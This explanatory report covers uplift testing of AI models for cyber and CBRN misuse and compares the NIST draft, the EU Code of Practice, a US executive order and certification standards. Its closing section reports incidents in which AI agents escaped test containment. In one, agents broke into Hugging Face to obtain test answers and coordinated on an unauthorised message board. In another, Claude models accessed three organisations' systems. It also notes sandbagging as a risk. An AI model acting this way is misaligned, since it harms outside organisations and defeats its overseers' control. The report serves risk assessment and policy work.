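# Testing AI models for cyber and biological misuse: what voluntary standards require, and whether it is worth the cost

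## What uplift testing is and what a voluntary standard can require

Large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer technical questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. Knowledge that helps a virologist or a network administrator may also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak or break into a power company. Uplift testing tries to measure how much more able a person is to cause a given harm with an AI model than without it. This increase in ability is called *uplift*. The harms are large, chiefly cyberattacks and biological attacks. Developers' policies usually group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN.

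Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that governments have mostly required developers to disclose how they manage these risks and have seldom prescribed technical measures. This leaves much of the choice of tests to developers and to voluntary standards, which are published requirements or recommendations that an organisation may choose to follow.

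A voluntary standard for uplift testing would first have to define "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for changes in performance between model versions. Without a definition, a developer could meet the standard by measuring any of these. The word also implies an improvement, but AI access may make no difference or may make people worse at a task.

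### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

To measure uplift on a harmless task, a researcher might ask 200 volunteers with no training in accountancy to each complete a tax return for an invented small business. She randomly assigns half of them to work with internet search alone and gives the other half a new AI model as well. If 20 of the 100 people in the first group get the return right and 50 of the 100 in the second do, the uplift is 30 percentage points (50 minus 20) or, as a ratio, 2.5 (50 divided by 20).

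The *baseline* is whatever the comparison group is allowed to use, which here is internet search without AI. Suppose the researcher repeats the experiment but lets the comparison group use last year's chatbot, and 44 of them succeed. The uplift shrinks to 6 points, even though the new model is the same and its users do no worse.

| Task | Comparison group may use | Success without the new model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
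|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | Internet search, no AI | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |
| Ordinary return | Internet search and last year's chatbot | 44% | 50% | 6 points | 1.14 |
| Much harder return | Internet search, no AI | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |

The choice between points and ratios matters because, as the last row shows, the harder return has the largest ratio but the smallest difference. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, and they would give that result the closest scrutiny because the model has made an incapable person capable. That is reasonable, but an infinite ratio can also occur by chance in a small group. If none of 100 people succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.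 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues for absolute figures, with the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If a report gives both success rates, readers can calculate the ratio and the difference.

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and other available models already make possible. It depends on uplift, how many people will try, and how much damage a success would do. A 30-point uplift therefore adds no risk if nobody makes the attempt, while a 3-point uplift may add a great deal if success would be catastrophic.

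The choice of baseline becomes contentious here. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers are inconsistent about which one they use. A post-AI baseline can hide risk that builds up over successive models. If five models in a row each raise success on the tax return by 6 points over the last, each increase looks small, but together they raise the volunteers' success rate from 20% to 50%.

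*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks used competitors' models as a reference point, explicitly or implicitly. A company might then relax its own protections because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. This can be reasonable, because holding back a model protects nobody if it adds nothing to what anyone can already download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that such a release adds minimal risk, but notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with those already available. The argument is weakest for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their files and the developer cannot withdraw them later. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial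 Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open release only against the one before.

Both baselines are useful. The pre-AI figure measures how much AI as a whole has changed people's abilities, and the post-AI figure measures how much this release changes them. If a standard doesn't specify the baseline, the developer can choose whether to report 30 points or 6.

### Four questions that are easy to run together

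Suppose the AI model, working alone, completes 80 of 100 tax returns correctly. Volunteers who use it still complete only 50 correctly, because some ask the wrong question, distrust a right answer or copy it down incorrectly. How much the model helps a person is therefore a separate question from what it can do alone.

Suppose the developer sets the model to decline tax questions. The model still has the ability, but the volunteers might drop back to 25 correct returns, or only to 45 if rewording the request gets round the refusal. Whether *safeguards* block the help is therefore another separate question. Safeguards are refusals, filters, monitoring, restricted access and other measures to stop a capable model from helping attackers. These figures also don't show how many people would attempt the task without being asked, since the researcher told her volunteers to do it. Estimating the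 likelihood of an attack requires other evidence, about who has the motive and the means.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, has separate practices for estimating the likelihood and impact of misuse, measuring capability, and attacking the safeguards. It addresses how much a model would help an attacker by advising a comparison with the tools attackers already have. The draft also gives a warning that applies to every test: most attacks need a chain of steps, a model may help with only some of them, and controls on physical materials may do more to determine the real risk.

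Testers who merge the questions can overestimate or underestimate the risk. A high exam score alone does not show that a model is dangerous. If a model refused to help in a trial and participants gained nothing, that is poor evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because users can remove the refusals.

Developers have tended to base their rules on what a model can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an "if-then" structure in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), in which, if a model reaches the threshold, the developer must show that protections are adequate before going further. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that these rules use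 ability as a proxy for risk, which safety engineers normally express as the likelihood and severity of a harm. US aviation rules, for instance, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours.

Many capability thresholds contain no number. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift" that would enable a non-specialist to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks it down for not defining "material". A developer could run an excellent trial, find an uplift of 6 points, and still not know whether the model had crossed the threshold.

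### Whose ability

Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A novice lacks the basics and so has the most to learn, but may not know how to get good answers or notice when an answer is wrong. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner said that a complete newcomer to generative AI would probably show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trained specialist already has the basics, so the likely gains are speed and help with parts of a problem outside their field. A state team has specialists, laboratories and money, so a model may hardly change whether it succeeds, though it could make the work faster or cheaper. Even a small gain for such a team can matter more than a large one for a novice, because the team can do far more damage.

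A single average doesn't show how the gains were distributed among participants, which matters a great deal for a safety decision. An average gain of 5 points could mean that everyone improved slightly, or that one participant in ten was a specialist whose chance of success rose by 50 points while the rest gained nothing.

Developers' policies often describe potential attackers vaguely. Zhang surveyed twelve of them. Magic, a company that builds coding models, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others referred only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Even when the description is precise, researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ.

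### Three families of test

*Automated tests* give the model questions or computer tasks and score the results, with no human participant. They are cheap, and testers can repeat them on every new model. They are the main form of *capability evaluation*, which tests what the model itself can do. Testers infer from the results how useful the model would be to an attacker.

In *expert red-teaming*, specialists probe a model for dangerous help and judge its answers. They can follow up on interesting answers, which a fixed exam does not allow, and look for ways around the safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that such exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears and rarely include a baseline, so they don't show what the same people could have found with a search engine.

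A *human uplift study* compares people who have an AI model with similar people who do not, as in the tax example. Most of these studies assign participants at random, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the model. This is the only one of the three families that measures help to a person directly. It is also the slowest to repeat, because each new model needs new participants.

Some risk modellers avoid that cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) names uplift studies as a possible source of evidence but uses automated tests, which are inexpensive and widely available, to estimate how much models help attackers. Inferring a person's success from a model's score then depends on judgement.

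### What a standard can demand

In ISO and IEC international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An organisation must meet the requirements to truthfully claim that it conforms to a standard, but it can ignore the recommendations. Guidelines might not contain any requirements. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, for example, describes the practices in its guidelines as suggestions that may not suit every context, and it accepts alternatives that achieve the same objective.

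The verb in a standard matters less than what the standard asks the developer to do. At its most specific, a standard can name a test, such as a randomised trial with novices that compares using the model to using internet search. An auditor can easily check whether the developer ran the trial. But a named test quickly becomes outdated because, as Vaccaro and colleagues observe, models advance from week to week while a large trial can take months.

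A looser clause requires only a suitable test and leaves the method to the developer. It stays applicable for longer as technology changes, but it lets the developer, which has the most to gain from a low result, choose the task, participants and baseline.

A standard can also require developers to report what they did and found. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside a model, often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a one-sentence template that would supply much of this missing information. It covers who took part, what AI access they had, what they were compared with, over what period, and the size and uncertainty of the effect.

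The most demanding clause requires developers to add safeguards, restrict access, or delay a release when a test result crosses a threshold. Because tests can miss dangers, the clause may include a safety margin, so that developers must act before the measured danger reaches the limit. Ziosi and colleagues say that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes such a margin, but that developers' own thresholds often do not.

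A standard could require strong safeguards when a developer suspects a model is dangerous, without waiting for a trial to confirm it. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold that called for them. A standard that requires only a test is less useful, because a developer can meet it without acting on the result.

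A standard that starts out voluntary may not stay voluntary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes how a practice becomes possible, then easy, expected, rewarded and finally required. An earlier set of guidelines on open science took about a decade to go through a similar process. Law can speed this up. For example, the EU lets companies use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. A large customer can write a standard into a contract, which turns even a "should" into an obligation between the two parties. An insurer can make cover, or its price, depend on whether a developer follows the standard. After an accident, a court may treat a widely followed standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, even if the developer involved never signed up to it.

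## What published standards and codes ask developers to test

None of the published standards and codes covered here requires a developer to run a human uplift study. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, but mentions such studies only once, in a list of eight example methods. The standards and codes differ a good deal in what they require on how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, who else must test it, and what the developer must do after a bad result.

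### NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the draft guidelines described earlier, NIST AI 800-1. They are mainly for the companies that first develop large general-purpose models. The guidelines cover models that do well at tasks posing a serious risk to public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models with safeguards are still in scope, so a developer following the guidelines would still test a model that refuses dangerous requests.

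Before training a model, the developer studies similar models already in use and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. It then writes "threat profiles", each describing who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model would help with, and what harm would result. A criminal group and a state would get separate profiles even if both wanted the same help finding software flaws. These profiles would have to describe attackers much more specifically than the policies Zhang surveyed do.

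The developer estimates the marginal risk for each profile. The U.S. AI Safety Institute counts existing AI models among the tools attackers already have, so the baseline includes those models. In the tax example, a developer could report the 6 points and leave out the 30. The Institute recommends revising the estimates as evidence of real-world use comes in, which might reveal a risk that had built up over several releases. But its recommendations on risk assessment do not include a comparison with a world without AI.

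The practice on measuring capability has two stages. Testers can begin with automated or other inexpensive tests, mainly to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are inconclusive or point to a possible risk, testers move on to more expensive and precise measurements. The Institute warns that an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that a more realistic test does not confirm. The practice does not name human uplift studies, but one could serve as the second stage, as could a longer and more realistic computer task.

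At either stage, testers should try to get the model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*. They can adjust the instructions, train the model further on the task, or add *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends interpreting the results with the possibility in mind that attackers may have more time or money for elicitation than the testers did. It also recommends checking whether the test questions were in the model's training data, since a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is.

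A separate practice is to have a red team try to get around the safeguards. The team should be independent of the developer and have a clear goal and an incentive to reach it. If real attackers would have more expertise or time, the developer can compensate by giving the team extra access or an easier task. Any stand-in task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm, because otherwise the team might fail where an attacker would succeed. The Institute also suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards.

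The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider changing or delaying a release if they cannot adequately manage the risk. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, and a larger one where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. It sets no threshold, so each developer judges the remaining risk against its own tolerance and may weigh the costs of safeguards against their benefits. Two companies with the same test result could therefore make opposite release decisions and both say they had followed the guidelines.

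The Institute is more exacting about disclosure. It suggests that developers keep records detailed enough for others to reproduce each evaluation, and regularly publish reports on their methods and results. Developers can choose to share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

The second draft was considerably longer than the first, published in July 2024. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) credits comments from more than 70 experts and lists the changes. The Institute put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the guidelines to open models, and added advice for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers. It also added an appendix on measuring misuse risk and two long appendices that apply the guidelines, one to chemical and biological misuse and the other to cyber misuse.

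It makes sense to treat cyber and biological misuse separately. A cyberattack takes place largely on computers, so a model can carry out many of the steps itself while testers watch. A biological attack also requires materials and physical work, so a test of the model's knowledge leaves more of the attack unexamined. The protections differ too. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's list of possible measures suggests giving cybersecurity professionals early access to a model so that they can fix flaws and, for biology, working with scientists to improve the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

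The Institute released this draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had provided part of the authority for the draft. Comments closed in March 2025, and a year later NIST's page for the draft still had no mention of a final version. Developers can follow the draft, but they cannot claim to conform to a finished US standard on misuse testing.

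### The EU's Code of Practice

Signing the Code is voluntary, but its measures are worded as commitments ("Signatories will"), while the US guidelines offer suggestions. In the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments for companies whose models carry "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

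Every signatory, regardless of its business, must assess four risks: CBRN attacks and accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. For both CBRN and cyber, the danger includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could have. A trial with novices provides evidence about barriers to entry but does not show how much more damage a specialist could do with the model, so on its own it covers only half of the definition. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", just as Amazon leaves "material uplift" undefined.

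#### Does the Code require a human trial?

Measure 3.2 commits signatories to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" suited to the model and the risk. Some testing must be open-ended, to look for unexpected abilities. The example methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. Because these are only examples, a signatory can omit human uplift studies and still comply with the wording of the measure.

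The Code can be read more strictly. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as going beyond best practice, and they require tests with *external validity*, meaning results that are a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. Suppose a developer's only evidence for its claim that its model would not help a novice is the model's score on an exam. If good human trials exist for that kind of task, the European AI Office, which oversees the Code, could ask why the developer did not run one.

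Other parts of the text weaken this reading. Signatories may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, so they need not run more advanced tests on a model that fails even easy ones. The evaluations must assess a model's capabilities "and/or" its effects, among other things, so a signatory could argue that testing capability is enough. On balance, the Code allows human trials, and these may come to be expected for the most capable models, but a signatory that skipped them would have a reasonable defence.

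#### How well, and by whom

The Code sets much stricter requirements for the quality of testing. Results must be accurate for the setting tested, which signatories can show by using large enough samples, repeated runs and graders who do not know which answers came from which group. Testers must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming (*sandbagging*).

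Samwald and colleagues also specify that members of the testing team should have relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field. The team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough staff and computing power to find software faults or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. It also needs enough time, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

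Outside evaluators must also test the model, and they must have expertise in the risk and be financially and managerially independent of the developer. A signatory is exempt if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to find one. In the second case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible while qualified biosecurity evaluators are scarce, but it relies on the developer to count the missing evaluation against its own model.

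#### What follows from the result

Signatories must set risk tiers for each of the four named risks. The tiers must be measurable, must refer to what the model can do, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. When setting the safety margin in Measure 4.1, a signatory must consider that the model may improve after testing, that the testers may have missed some of its ability, and that attackers may get around the safeguards. For example, a signatory that set a threshold at an uplift of 30 points and knew its trial could be wrong by 10 might act at 20. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

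If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding. This is the strongest consequence in any of the texts discussed here. Its weakness is that each company writes the criteria that trigger it. The code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to justify those criteria and show them to the AI Office without redactions, but not to adopt common ones.

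#### Relief for small firms and for similar models

Small and medium-sized companies still have to do the testing, but they can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

The concession for "similarly safe or safer" models matters more, because signatories of any size can use it. The developer compares its new model with a reference model and must find no materially different way in which the new one could cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk. If the new model meets these conditions, the developer does not have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report on the model.

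This looks like a marginal-risk test, but Samwald and colleagues restrict which models can serve as the reference. The signatory must know the reference model's design and safeguards well. It is assumed to know these for its own models but will rarely know them for a rival's closed model, so it cannot easily justify a release by pointing to a competitor. The reference model must also have passed a full assessment or have been on sale before the Code was published. The second route seems generous because an older model may never have had such an assessment, although the signatory must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Developers can also disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk, though several such gains in a row could add up.

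The Code lets signatories compare their models with other companies' models in one place, the security commitment. That commitment does not require a signatory to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

#### What the public learns

Signatories must send the AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market. It must contain all the evaluation results relevant to the risk, an explanation of how they elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The random choice prevents a company from sending only its most reassuring examples. The code requires signatories to publish only a summary, with commercially sensitive details removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

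### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

The United States took a different approach on 2 June 2026, after concern about the hacking abilities of new models. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order's provisions on testing do not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

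The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Under the order, agencies cannot use these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit.

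Thirty days contain about 21 working days, close to the minimum that the Code's drafters consider appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough for automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but would rarely be enough for a large human trial unless the organisers had recruited participants in advance. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), officials asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. Testers would then see something near the real product, but they would find any problems when delaying the launch was most expensive.

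The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so most of what is known about it comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Fortune's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies can therefore guess that their most advanced models are covered but may not know whether their other models are.

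The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because a developer cannot recall an open model after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) gives a practical reason, which is that the framework depends on cooperation from companies that want good relations with the US government, and many of the best open models come from Chinese companies without that incentive. This does not explain why American open models should be exempt. Officials may have had doubts too, since Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they told AI companies in early August they were considering extending the framework to open models.

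#### How voluntary is it?

The order contains no equivalent of Measure 4.2. If the classified tests show that a model is very good at hacking, the designation leads to a request for early access and to a choice of trusted partners. The developer does not have to add safeguards or postpone the release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that dangerous models could escape scrutiny if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem.

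In practice, refusing may be risky. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center is a critic of the administration, and the Commerce Department used separate powers to impose the export controls. Still, a company deciding whether to submit its next model would consider both events. A stated consequence for refusing would be better than a possible penalty whose conditions nobody has written down.

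#### The argument over secrecy

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. A published cyber benchmark would show attackers which abilities officials consider most dangerous. Developers could also train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores much less meaningful. The other texts also allow some secrecy. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lets developers restrict sensitive details to national security authorities, and the Code's list of methods includes stand-in tests for classified material. Even Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which criticizes the framework, accepts that some technical detail should be classified.

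That case does not extend to the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold but not the framework, which observers had expected to see. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their model. A columnist for Semafor is less suspicious of the government's motives and thinks there is no settled method to hide yet. If so, publication would do little harm, and outside experts could help improve the method. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished by mid-October.

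The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order does have several departments develop the benchmark together and requires the director to consult other officials, but the director makes the final determination. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observes that this leaves the decision with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

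The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, so they could check the tests without making them public. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the government would make the final decision. The proposal would add some time and cost, and it would solve only part of the problem. The centres it names already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

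The US government may also be publishing less evidence from its own testing. In June 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), written by a US senator a year later, cites reports that the Center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, companies that want to compare their own results with the government's will have to rely on whatever officials choose to share.

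### Certification and international standards

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as handling customer requests or writing code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The standard has separate requirements for guardrails against the use of agents in cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

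Both requirements concern safeguards, and neither calls for measuring uplift. A company can meet them by showing that its agent blocks dangerous requests, without finding out how much the agent would help if the block failed. This is understandable, because most of the customers AIUC-1 is meant for build agents on other companies' models and could seldom afford or safely run a study of weapons-related help. But a bank that buys a certified agent learns little from the certificate about the underlying model, and can't tell whether the model's developer measured uplift.

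ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its requirements use the binding "shall", and auditors can certify organisations against them. An organisation must assess the risks of its AI, consider the effects on individuals and society, and define how it will check that its systems work as intended. The standard applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and it does not mention uplift tests, biological weapons or thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A developer could therefore obtain the certificate without testing for uplift. If it did include uplift testing in its own risk process, an auditor could check whether it had followed that process.

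The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The drafts deal with matters like risk management, data quality and cybersecurity, which here means protecting an AI system from attack. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models cover the risk that a system could help someone attack others. The Code allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, but neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the high-risk drafts contain anything specific on uplift testing.

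### The texts compared

| Text | Who is covered | Which harms | Which test | Who runs it | What follows from a bad result | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute: NIST AI 800-1 (draft) | Developers of large models with dangerous potential | CBRN, cyber and other deliberate misuse | Inexpensive capability tests, then costlier ones if needed; red-teaming of safeguards | Developer, with an independent red team | Advice to add safeguards, or to limit or delay release | Regular reports, as a recommendation |
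| Samwald and colleagues: Code of Practice | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk | CBRN, cyber, loss of control, manipulation | State-of-the-art evaluations; human uplift studies are optional | Developer and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | No release or further development until the risk meets the developer's own criteria | A summary, where necessary; the AI Office gets the full report |
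| The White House: Order 14409 and framework | Developers that volunteer; reportedly closed models only | Cyber | Classified benchmark | Federal agencies; the NSA director makes the final determination | Request for up to 30 days' access; no duty to add safeguards | The order, but not the framework, benchmark or threshold |
| AIUC-1 | Companies that seek certification for an AI agent | Cyber and CBRN misuse, among others | Checks on guardrails; no uplift measurement in the misuse requirements | Company and outside assessors | The company may not get or keep its certificate | The standard and the certificate |
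| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Whichever the organisation identifies | Whichever the organisation chooses | Organisation; auditors check its process | Whatever its own risk process requires | The certificate; the standard is for sale |

Binding laws back some of these voluntary texts. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks. Samwald and colleagues caution that following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. A provider that does not sign the Code must show the European Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties, and can be fined if it fails.

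California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they draw on national and international standards and industry best practice, but the law does not make NIST's draft or ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory. A developer that skips a human trial before a major release breaks the law only if its framework promised one. The law may therefore discourage developers from making the specific commitments that would be most useful. New York's RAISE Act introduces similar duties on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a large developer to publish a testing policy and then ignore it.

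## What incidents show, and how they have changed the requirements

AI models helped people carry out a growing number of cyberattacks in late 2025 and 2026, but the incidents that drew the most attention had no human attacker. There is no publicly known case of someone carrying out a biological attack with a model's help. Incidents therefore provide limited evidence about uplift. A criminal who uses a model to break into a company may be more able because of it, but a break-in by a model acting on its own shows what the model can do without increasing anyone's ability. It may also show a failure of *containment*, meaning that the developer did not keep the model inside the systems where it was supposed to work.

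### Hackers who used a model

In November 2025 Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out autonomous attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this method had since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. An espionage group with apparent links to the Russian state used AI at every stage of its operations, which targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals who appeared to belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

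These are the clearest cases of people using a model to attack others, but they are poor measurements of uplift. Anthropic defines uplift here as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and looks at the speed, scale and depth of the attack. Nobody observed the same attackers working without AI, so the comparison rests on the investigators' judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

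The Russian group presumably had skilled people already, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. AI probably helped both groups do their existing work faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic also mentions an activist hacker who used stolen access keys to run a campaign against several victims. That case is better evidence that AI can give someone a new ability, provided the hacker lacked it before.

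The cases are even less informative about the marginal risk of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic notes that anyone can download free software that automates much of the same work, and a hacker whom Claude refuses can try another company's model. The investigators saw something closer to uplift against a pre-AI baseline, which is the change that AI as a whole has made.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in the report involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. Mythos had been among the models that caused the most alarm, because in spring 2026 it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws. No attacker or victim was involved, so this was a discovery about capability rather than an incident. Anthropic has kept Mythos from the general public and says it has found no malicious hacking with the model.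 This may be because the restrictions worked or because attackers found weaker models good enough.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The following week OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and had done it during a test of how well they could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses in its products and made the models less likely to refuse. The test environment had no direct access to the internet, but the models found a way out through a previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

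Shivam (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI staff traced the activity to agents using the message board, but decided that they did not need to stop the test. The behaviour had begun in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security.

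In this incident, agents acted on their own and containment failed. No attacker gained anything, so it was not a case of uplift. The break-in still matters for uplift testing, because a high score on a hacking test is only worrying if the ability carries over to real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks in simulated networks. OpenAI accepted that the incident implied such models could do the same outside a simulation. A person who could direct one without its safeguards might need little skill of their own. The incident does not show how much help an ordinary customer could get with the safeguards on.

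OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic’s Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), the review covered more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs.

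That is a low rate, but Anthropic found the incidents only when it reviewed its records. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed either. These were also containment failures, and at both companies the test itself created the danger.

### How strong is the biological evidence?

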